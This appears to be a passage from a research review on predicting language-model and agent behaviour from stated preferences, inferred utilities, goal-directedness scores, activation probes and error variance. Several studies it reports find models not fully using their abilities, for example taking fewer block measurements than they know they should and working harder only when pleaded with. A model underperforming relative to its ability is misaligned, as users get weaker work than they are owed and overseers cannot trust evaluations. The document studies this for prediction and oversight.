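Stated preferences predict some behaviour very well. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They asked each model to choose between every possible pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and turned the choices into a ranking. When they asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly, the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same, and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

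In separate conversations, the researchers asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The models' preferences correlated with their advice at 0.94 to 0.98, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when the question was how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. The models also refused to give advice more often when it concerned entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Their reasons for refusing differed too. In three models, nearly all refusals about the best-liked entities described the donation as a personal decision, compared with 51% to 61% of refusals about the least-liked ones.

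The results were much weaker when the preferences could affect only how well a model did a task. Slama and colleagues gave the models a passage and a yes-or-no question about it, and told them that a correct answer would help the user win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, two showed no reliable relationship, and one tended to be less accurate for them. The effects were tiny. One of the first two models answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entity and 89.5% for its most preferred.

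They then tried longer tasks in which the models worked as agents, looking up information or solving computer security puzzles. They found no effect of preferences, but they tested only the five most and five least preferred entities for each model, with five attempts at each task, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman's result is stronger evidence against an effect because they made many more comparisons and showed that their test could detect a change in effort.

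The successful predictions concerned questions very similar to the original ones. Asking which entity a user should support is almost the same as asking which entity the model prefers, so any process that produced one answer would probably produce the other. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences. But the correct answer to a reading question is the same whoever gets the prize. A preference would predict accuracy only if it affected how carefully the model reads, and the elicitation gives no direct evidence that it does.

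Preferences can predict even the same type of behaviour less well in a new setting. All five models refused donation advice more often for entities they liked less, but only one showed this pattern on the reading questions. Another refused more often for entities it preferred, a third showed no reliable pattern, and the other two never refused.

### Whether the incentives were too weak

Despite these null results, the models may have preferences but not strong enough reasons to act on them. People who sincerely want pandas to survive don't always write better essays when someone promises to help pandas.

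A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose extra effort would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and the model assigns a 4% probability to the sponsor being real. If saving the pandas is worth 20 units to the model, the average gain from extra effort is 0.25 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.2 units. For an outcome worth 2 units, the gain is 0.02. If the effort itself is worth −0.3 units to the model, it should make no extra effort in either case, even though it values one outcome ten times as much as the other.

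The results count against the opposite explanation, that the two outcomes had the same effect because the models liked both. Most of the less preferred outcomes still saved a life, so a model could rank them low and still be glad to bring them about. If it had no reason to save effort, it would do its best for both outcomes, and its work would be better than when nothing was at stake. But the models did no better even for their preferred outcomes, although the plea for effort showed that there was room for improvement.

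The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and this is harder to rule out. A commenter on the post suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The post's author replied that the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning seldom expressed suspicion. But a model that thought the offer was probably fictional might still avoid helping with a biological weapon, yet not work harder to benefit pandas.

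Another possible explanation, which Slama and colleagues suggest, is that heavy training to be helpful gives models a desire to do tasks well that outweighs any preference about who benefits. If so, preferences should have more influence in models with less of this training, or in situations where it is unclear what being helpful requires. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations that the models learned from text and that have little to do with what guides their actions. Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum in their experiments and think learned associations probably explain their results.

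The incentives may have been too weak to affect the models' writing, which is a good reason not to conclude that the models want nothing. But the fitted utilities still failed to predict writing quality. To defend them as predictors, one would have to say beforehand how large or believable an incentive must be to affect a model's work. A test could then offer incentives above and below that threshold.

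### Making models do what they choose

Most elicitation questions have no consequences for the model, whatever it answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model named one of two options on the first line of its reply and then had to do it. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. In others, the model chose which of two questions to answer or which of two office tasks to begin.

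Models were generally more likely to choose the short version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than the short version of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors, even when the two would produce the same amount of text. A general preference for writing less would not explain this difference. Wang and colleagues argue that developers would have no reason to train an assistant to dislike tedious work, since many customers want an assistant for that work. Models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

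One of their experiments used what models wrote when free to choose the topic to predict which questions they would prefer. The models usually wrote contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. The researchers then had a language model compose questions whose answers would resemble those essays, and mixed them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the composed questions, often by a wide margin.

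Wang and colleagues describe this as a preference for leisure. But a next-token account makes the same prediction, because the composed questions call for text that the models tend to produce anyway. One could test between the two accounts by looking for a subject that a model often writes about without being asked but avoids when given a choice, or by offering it a familiar subject in a tedious format.

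The choices also depended on the order of the options. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences among questions, which agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues found for stated preferences. For office work, however, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured the first or the second option regardless of what it was. A forecaster would need to know about this bias as well as the model's preferences. The researchers recorded which tasks the models chose but not whether they did better on the ones they preferred, so the measured preferences are not direct evidence of how well a model does the work.

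### Inferring costs from medical decisions

Another approach infers preferences from the decisions one wants to predict. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the four medical tasks from the same researchers' earlier work on stated beliefs. In each task, a model estimates the probability of a disease and separately decides whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

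Suppose a model's decisions reflect a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. If it gives a 20% chance of disease, the average penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for ruling the disease out, so deferring is best at 0.5. At a 5% chance, ruling it out is best, with an average penalty of 0.2, and at 60%, diagnosing is best, with 0.4. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards, using noisy-optimal choice to find the penalties that best explained each model's decisions given the probabilities it had stated.

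They also asked the models to report the costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the stated probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

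The inferred costs did better for every model, though only slightly for Llama. They had an advantage because they were inferred from the same decisions they were used to explain. Some of the agreement may also be uninformative. In some settings the models almost always deferred, so predicting deferral every time would have worked well there without any knowledge of costs.

A more demanding test used the inferred costs to predict how the models would respond to new instructions. The researchers told each model to use a particular set of costs. They calculated how much its performance, judged by those costs, should improve if it adopted them and kept its stated beliefs. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was 0.56, so the inferred costs gave a moderately good idea of where the instructions would help most. The models usually moved towards the requested costs, but some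 moved too far, some not far enough, and some in the wrong direction.

The same method failed when the researchers gave the models accurate probabilities of disease. If beliefs and preferences were separate, better probabilities should have changed the models' decisions without changing their preferences. The correlation between forecast and actual improvement was −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with slightly smaller real ones. The models had begun to act as if deferring were worse than before, so including a number in the prompt had apparently changed their preferences as well as their information.

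Refitting the costs after each change raised the two correlations to 0.91 and 0.75. A utility function can therefore still describe the models' decisions after the new prompt, but these correlations don't measure how well it predicts them, because the costs were refitted to those same decisions.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model may act against its preferences because it plans badly. For example, a player who contributes little to a shared fund may not care about others, or may have overlooked how contributions bring returns in later rounds. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated preferences and decision errors together, using games in which private gain could conflict with other aims.

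Their utility function combines the model's own payoff X, its partner's payoff Y and an environmental outcome E:

U = (1/10) × { m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + e × E }

The weights m, q and e set how much money, inequality and the environment count in the model's goals, and a is the share of m that applies to the partner's money. Other numbers describe how the model falls short of pursuing these goals perfectly. It may discount the future, look only one step ahead, choose imprecisely, tend to repeat its last action or occasionally act at random.

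Abels and colleagues tested versions of Gemma, Muse and Qwen in three games. In the simplest, each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a common fund. If each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8, contributing one leaves the player 0.5 tokens worse off and the partner 0.8 better off. A player who cares only about the money each of them gets, with weight a on the partner's and 1 − a on its own, should therefore contribute if 0.8 × a is greater than 0.5 × (1 − a), which is true when a is above about 0.38. The other two games involved preventing a shared loss and managing a resource that could run out. The models played against scripted partners whose rules they knew, so they didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

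The researchers also elicited preferences with 15 standard or newly designed tasks, most of which asked the model to divide money between itself and others or to give up money for the environment. When given no instructions about what to value, all three models appeared to care about their partner's payoff about as much as their own, and a good deal about the environment. In the games, their estimated concern for the partner was close to zero, and for the environment it was much lower than in the tasks. With the numbers in the example above, the elicited preferences would predict that a model contributes its tokens, while the preferences inferred from the games would predict that it keeps them.

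Poor planning cannot fully explain this difference, because the difference also appeared in final rounds, when there was nothing left to plan for. Predictions based on the elicitation tasks consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves.

Preferences inferred from the games predicted behaviour better. Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 personas with different priorities, fitted preferences and errors to the models' choices in some scenarios, and predicted their choices in others. The predictor that used both preferences and errors generally did better than one that assumed the model would pursue its instructed priorities perfectly. It also did better than predictors that fitted only the preferences or only the errors.

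The fitted predictors remained useful in a different game without refitting. They were usually at least as accurate at predicting the model's choices as a perfect planner that knew the persona's instructed priorities. Their advantage in log loss was much larger, but mainly because the planner made nearly certain forecasts, which log loss penalises heavily when they are wrong.

These comparisons are between goal-based predictors, so they don't show that goals predict behaviour in the games better than a table of habits or another language model would. The personas' instructions also stayed the same from one game to the next, which would help behaviour carry over. Abels and colleagues caution that fitting preferences and mistakes together doesn't guarantee that there is only one way to separate them.

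### Similar decisions and real consequences

In the medical and game studies, preferences inferred from decisions predicted behaviour better than preferences measured in other ways. But the inferred preferences came from decisions much like the ones being predicted, and this similarity may explain most of their success. The donation study supports that explanation, since preferences that the models merely stated predicted their advice almost perfectly. The medical and game results are therefore not enough reason to ignore what models say they prefer and look only at what they choose when something is at stake.

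Eliciting preferences through choices rather than self-description is not enough to predict conduct either. The tasks that failed to predict behaviour in the games already had models choose between payoffs. The stakes in the games were no more real than in those tasks, since the models earned imaginary tokens, and no patient depended on the medical decisions. But the games involved a different kind of decision, in which the models had to weigh several aims at once while taking account of a partner.

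An experiment could separate the effects of similarity and consequences by fitting preferences to tasks that models must actually perform, as Wang and colleagues did, and then using those preferences to predict a very different kind of behaviour. For example, researchers could assign tasks at random and check whether models do better work on those they would have chosen. Models may choose tasks they are good at, so the researchers would also need to measure each model's performance on every task when asked for its best effort. If a model fell further below its best on the tasks it disliked, its preferences would have predicted how hard it works.

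## Predicting the actions of agents in tasks

An agent's prompt usually states its goal, so a forecaster can know the intended goal without eliciting preferences. In a simple enough task, the forecaster can also work out which actions serve that goal and compare them with what the agent does. But when the agent acts badly, this comparison doesn't show whether it was unable to find a better action or didn't use the ability it had. The difference matters for prediction because a more emphatic prompt might help in the second case but not in the first.

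### Separating ability from pursuit

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. The score is

goal-directedness = (agent's result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. Suppose that random play scores 10 points in some task, the agent could score 18 by using its abilities fully, and it actually scores 14. Its goal-directedness is (14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5. A perfect player might score 30, but that doesn't affect the result, because the agent is compared only with what it could do itself. MEG makes no such allowance for lack of skill. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated the agent's abilities.

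Estimating how well a model could do on a whole task is difficult, so the researchers chose tasks that divide naturally into subtasks and tested each model on the subtasks separately. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every subtask as well as it had in the separate tests.

In the tasks, a model writes commands to move blocks that are each 5 to 10 cm tall. One command measures a block's height with a random error of about 10%, and the prompt explains that repeated measurements give a better estimate. The simplest task is to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. Its subtask is to state the height of a single block, and the model can measure the block any number of times before answering.

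Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm tall. The simulation draws an error for each block from the errors the model made in the subtask, say −0.2, −0.8 and +0.6 cm. The estimated heights are then 8.8, 7.2 and 7.6 cm, so the simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 16 cm instead of 17. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the result expected if the model fully uses its ability.

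In a second task, the prompt gave the blocks' heights and asked the model to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required the model to build the towers, while the software replaced about a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

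The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them with more capable ones. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their apparent shortfalls on the tasks that required measuring were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then did not. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far from what it could have achieved.

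Nobody seems to have repeated the block-building tests on the models of late 2026. But Zhou and Ackerman found that pleading with models for effort improved the models' writing, which suggests that newer models don't always use their full abilities either.

A low score could still reflect a lack of ability, because a model that can do every step of a task may be unable to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed problems when they could solve each step separately. Switching to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reduced this failure rate from 49% to 18%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, describes the same problem in agents that make most of their tool calls correctly but still fail the task.

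The number of measurements is therefore better evidence than the score. A model that measures a block five times when measuring is its only task needs little extra skill to do the same before building a tower. The researchers also found that longer transcripts did not explain the drop. However, the score measures only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they may have been pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, which training could have encouraged.

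The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a way to forecast an agent's score on a new task. If random play would score 20 and an agent using its full ability would score 30, an agent with a goal-directedness of 0.5 should score about 25. The study did not test such numerical forecasts, which would predict only the agent's score, not its individual actions.

### Forecasting moves in a grid

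*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined individual actions. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public. It could see the whole of a grid drawn as text and had to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid.

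The simplest goal-based forecast is that the agent will take a shortest path to the goal. This forecast requires only the grid and the rules of movement. It was right for 97.3% of moves on 7 by 7 grids, and its accuracy fell steadily to 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. It was always right on grids without interior walls, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

These percentages make the open grids look easier to predict than they are. If the goal on an open grid is up and to the right, moving up and moving right are equally good and both count as correct, so an agent that moved at random would be right half the time. A forecaster who gave each of those two moves a probability of one half would never be wrong by this measure, but would still lose 1 bit per move. The densest mazes have no loops, so only one move is best at each step. A forecaster who gave that move a probability of 0.666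 and split the rest equally among the other three would lose about 1.45 bits per move, compared with 2 bits for giving all four moves equal probability.

Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the agent's performance. A fixed habit, such as preferring to move right, would have helped on some versions and hurt on others, so such habits explain little of its success.

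Adding a key to the grid revealed a weakness in the goal-based forecast. When the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were on a shortest path. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. A next-token account could have predicted that the mistakes would tend to be towards the key, whereas a forecast based on the agent trying to reach the goal square predicts only that mistakes should be rare.

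### Reading the agent's activations

All these forecasts rely on what an outsider can see. Researchers who have a model's weights can also use a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover a fact, such as the agent's location, from the model's activations. They run the model on many grids, record its activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each recording with that fact. They then train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

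In the same study, the researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and just before it moved. A probe used these activations and the coordinates of a square to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open space. Repeating this for every square produced a map of the grid as the model apparently represented it. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, classified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% correctly. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were blurred, but on average they were less than two squares from the true positions.

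Shortest paths on the decoded maps correctly predicted 82.5% of the agent's moves on average, compared with about 87% for shortest paths on the true grid, and they did slightly worse at every grid size. If the decoded maps showed the agent's beliefs accurately, including the mistaken ones, they should have predicted its moves better than the true grid did.

The decoded maps accounted for some mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. This figure needs a baseline, because even a map with the goal in a random place would make some wrong moves look right, especially in open areas, where two of the four moves are often good. In the densest mazes, where such coincidences are rarest, the figure was only 37.4%. When the researchers accepted up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more moves than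 the true grid did. This result is hard to interpret, because accepting more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

Another probe predicted the next move directly and was correct 41.5% of the time using activations recorded before reasoning and 66.5% using those recorded after. With the activations from before reasoning, it also predicted the next five moves in the right order in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance, so these activations contained some information about a longer plan.

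### From beliefs and values to a move

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They recorded 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total, and tried to estimate the agent's beliefs and values separately.

Probes supplied the beliefs, as probabilities for where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred the values by inverse reinforcement learning, without assuming that the agent wanted to reach the goal. They gave each state a value equal to a weighted sum of the activations the model typically had in that state. They then predicted moves by noisy-optimal choice, where each move's utility was the value of the state it would lead to. They set β to 1 and chose the weights that made the agent's observed moves most probable. They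 tested the predictions on states they had not used for fitting.

The inferred values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Random guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. The 29.2% figure is for moves that the researchers made the model choose without any reasoning, not the moves it went on to make. Some directions were much more common than others among these forced moves, so always guessing the most common one would have beaten 25%, and perhaps 29.2% too. The 29.2% figure is therefore little evidence that the inferred values were useful.

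Even 45.2% is low compared with the earlier study, in which 98.7% of the same model's moves in grids with a key and a door were on a shortest path. The grids were different, and the 98.7% counts any of several equally good moves as correct, but neither difference seems likely to explain so large a gap. The stated goal probably predicted the agent's moves much better than the values inferred from its activations did.

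The activations did contain enough information to distinguish good moves from bad ones. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, Okcu and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the moves of a perfect planner instead of the agent's own. Its accuracy on held-out data was 96.0% for the planner's moves, compared with 45.4% for the agent's.

The researchers then measured how well each move fitted the beliefs and values they had estimated:

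belief-action gap = expected value of the best single move − expected value of the move taken

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 that the agent is at square A and 0.3 that it is at square B. Moving up leads to a state worth 5 from A and 1 from B, so its expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from A and 6 from B, so its expected value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. If the agent moves right, the gap between its move and the better one is 0.6. An agent that knew where it was could choose the better move in each case, so its expected value would be 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3. The value of knowing its position is therefore 5.3 − 3.8 = 1.5. The researchers report this value separately so that they don't count uncertainty as inconsistency.

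The average gap was 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs also became less precise, with the probe finding the agent's exact square in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But they fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, choosing values that made the observed moves look good, and the fit was better after reasoning. Some of the fall in the gap may reflect that better fit.

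In three cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It seems to have known this and failed to act on it, but it may have worked this out only when asked.

### Interrupting the reasoning

A forecaster can also stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it choose a move immediately. Okcu and colleagues did this for 1,276 decisions, at up to 80 points in each. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35. In the final quarter, the average was 0.92, and at the last point tested, the forced answer always matched the eventual move.

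The model's preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning (the median was 49%). The researchers could identify this point only by looking at the rest of the reasoning, so a forecaster can't use it to decide when to stop. A more practical figure is that when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would change again.

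Changes in belief explained few of these changes of preference. The researchers asked the model six questions about the grid, such as whether there was a wall to its left, at many points in a smaller set of decisions. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. A forecaster would have to find another belief that changed, or accept that the model often changed its choice without changing its view of the grid.

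The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, it gave an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that had followed that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. Adding one sentence that named another move as correct switched the answer in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

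Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe reading the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning could predict quite well how decided the model was. But pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. The earlier study also found that simple edits at a single layer did not change the agent's moves. A probe can therefore predict well even if editing the activations it reads is not a practical way to change the model's behaviour.

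### What each predictor was allowed to see

The forecasts above used very different information:

| Predictor | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The four directions | 25% right |
| Shortest path to the goal | The grid, the rules and the stated goal | 78.7% to 97.3% right, depending on grid size |
| Inferred values, after reasoning | The grid's rules, past moves and activations | 45.2% right |
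| Next-move probe, before reasoning | Past moves and activations | 41.5% right |
| Next-move probe, after reasoning | Past moves and activations | 66.5% right |
| Forced answer, first tenth of the reasoning | The model itself and its reasoning so far | Average probability of 0.35 for the eventual move |
| Forced answer, end of the reasoning | The model itself and nearly all its reasoning | 100% right |

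The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the grids differed and the shortest-path forecast could be right in more than one way. Still, the forecast that used the least information about the model did very well. It needed no training examples, and anyone could apply it to a new grid.

The forced answer is the most accurate predictor, but it uses the model to predict itself after the model has nearly finished choosing, so it is not a rival explanation of the model's behaviour. It can help someone block a dangerous action just before it happens, but not decide whether to use the agent at all.

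A fair comparison between a probe and an outside observer gives both information up to the same moment. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this for predictions about later events in a story. Its text-only predictors get the story up to the exact character where the researchers recorded the activations, with the same training examples and events to predict as the probe. In the grid studies, an equivalent observer would read the grid and the model's reasoning so far. By the end, the move often appears in that reasoning, so the observer might well do better than the probe's 66.5%.

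### Systematic and random error

If an agent behaves differently when it repeats the same task, no forecaster who knows only the task can predict every run. Suppose a coding agent's repairs fail 20% of a project's tests. A forecaster can predict every result if the same tests fail each time and it learns which ones they are. But if each test fails at random in one run out of five, even the best forecast has an average log loss of 0.722 bits per test. This limit applies whether the forecast is based on goals, tables or classifiers.

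Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random in this sense. They split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ from one run to the next. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. In one experiment, agents attempted each of 500 programming tasks 30 times, and the researchers recorded which of each project's tests passed. If an agent passes a test in 80% of runs, the total error is 0.2, made up of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance, so error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

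For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Across many tests, it is roughly the chance that the agent would pass a test it has failed if it tried again.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and found that error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Within a task, errors were also more random in runs with more actions than usual, even though those runs scored about the same. As models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones. The researchers expect that when very capable AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

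Several posts on the forum LessWrong dispute this conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of the error that comes from variance. The link with the pass rate strengthens this objection, because an agent that fails each test once in a thousand runs is almost perfectly predictable but has an error-incoherence of 0.999. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The amount of variance matters more to a forecaster than its share of the error.

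*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of reasoning length. Perhaps a short argument can make only a few of the possible answers look plausible, while a longer one can support more. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than programming tasks. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

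Bias can also come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. An agent that always fails a test because it can't do the task has a large bias and no variance. Researchers would still have to measure ability separately, as in the block-building study, to find out whether a systematic error reflects a goal. Random error doesn't rule out a goal either, since an agent with a goal makes random errors under noisy-optimal choice.

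Newer agents still vary considerably between runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks did not stay in the same category of pass, partial success or fail. They also describe a way to calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks:

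share = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

Suppose an agent passes half its tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The variance between tasks is 0.09. The variance within tasks is 0.09 for the first half and 0.21 for the second, or 0.15 on average. Even a forecaster who knew every task's true pass rate could therefore account for only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.15) = 37.5% of the variance in results. A goal ascription that accounted for 30% would be 80% complete (30 / 37.5), in the sense used by Fudenberg and colleagues.

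An agent can get the same result on different runs while taking different actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the consistency of results and actions separately. They score the consistency of results as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. For actions, they compare how often each type occurs in different runs and how many changes would turn one run's sequence into another's. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability, which also includes how well agents cope with faults and how accurately they judge their own chances of success.

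If an agent reliably reaches the same result in different ways, that is good evidence that it has the goal ascribed to it. For example, if a coding agent gets a program working in all of 20 runs but uses a different series of commands each time, the goal predicts the result correctly every time, while a table of the agent's habits predicts the commands badly. Rabanser and colleagues generally count such variation as a fault because it makes an agent harder to audit.

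## Forecasts in ordinary language and disputed explanations

People almost always describe a language model's goals in ordinary language rather than with a utility function. They say that a chatbot wants to please its users, or that an agent cares more about finishing than about doing the job properly. These descriptions contain no probabilities, so someone has to work out what they imply about the model's behaviour. Researchers can therefore test whether a description contains useful information by comparing forecasts. If it does, people who have read it should predict the model's behaviour better than people who haven't.

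### A forecasting contest

A full test would start with behaviour that none of the forecasters has seen, such as what a coding agent did in 200 new tasks. The researchers would randomly divide the forecasters into three groups. The first group reads a description of the agent's goals, for example that it wants the program to work but also wants to finish quickly. The second reads facts about the agent's training and prompt, with no mention of what it wants. The third learns only how often the agent has done each thing before, which is the base-rate baseline. All three groups read the same new situations and give a probability for each action the agent might take.

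The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier rule, which averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an agent runs the tests in eight tasks out of ten, a forecaster who always says 0.8 scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

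The Brier rule's penalty never exceeds 1, which suits human forecasters, who often say that something is certain and turn out to be wrong. Log loss would give them an infinite penalty. But the Brier rule is also more lenient towards overconfidence. A forecaster who always says 0.99 scores 0.196, which is better than always saying 0.5, but log loss ranks them in the opposite order. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see the forecasts.

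Several people should also write each description, because one badly written account of the agent's goals could produce worse forecasts than a well-written account of its training. The writers must not have seen the behaviour being forecast. A fourth group that reads all three kinds of information would show whether the goals add anything to the other two.

Nobody can stop forecasters who have only base rates from thinking about the agent's goals, so the contest measures how much a particular description of goals helps, not how well people would predict without the intentional stance. Language models could make the forecasts for less money than people, but they too have learned from text how AI assistants are supposed to behave.

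No study appears to have run this full three-way comparison. Researchers have tested parts of it, using people's expectations, models' explanations of their answers and models' predictions about themselves.

### What people expect after seeing a model succeed

People often form expectations about a model just by watching it work, without any description of it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa and colleagues collected data on how people's beliefs about a model's abilities change after they see its answers, and found that these changes are regular enough to predict. They also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it.

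An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so using a model makes sense only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. People trust a weak model with ten easy tasks out of a hundred. It gets all ten right and scores 10 points. A stronger model solves some very hard problems, so people trust it with fifty tasks. It gets 44 right and six wrong, and scores 44 − 54 = −10.

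The study measured expectations about ability, which forecasts based on goals also depend on. Someone who correctly believes that an agent wants a program to work will still predict its actions badly if they assume that it never misses easy faults because it can fix difficult ones. Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they got to know language models better, so the study's 2024 data may not describe how people judge the models of late 2026.

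### Whether a model's explanations help others predict it

A model can also supply the description itself, by answering a question and explaining its answer. A forecaster then uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to a related question. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for making such predictions counterfactual simulatability. To measure it, they must compare these forecasters with others who saw the first answer but not the explanation, because the answer alone is often enough to predict how the model will respond to a similar question.

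Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made this comparison for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most of the questions asked for a judgement about a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave. The follow-up questions used real profiles that differed from the first in one or two features. Five other language models predicted the answers with and without the explanations, and the researchers calculated

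normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, since models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have produced a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

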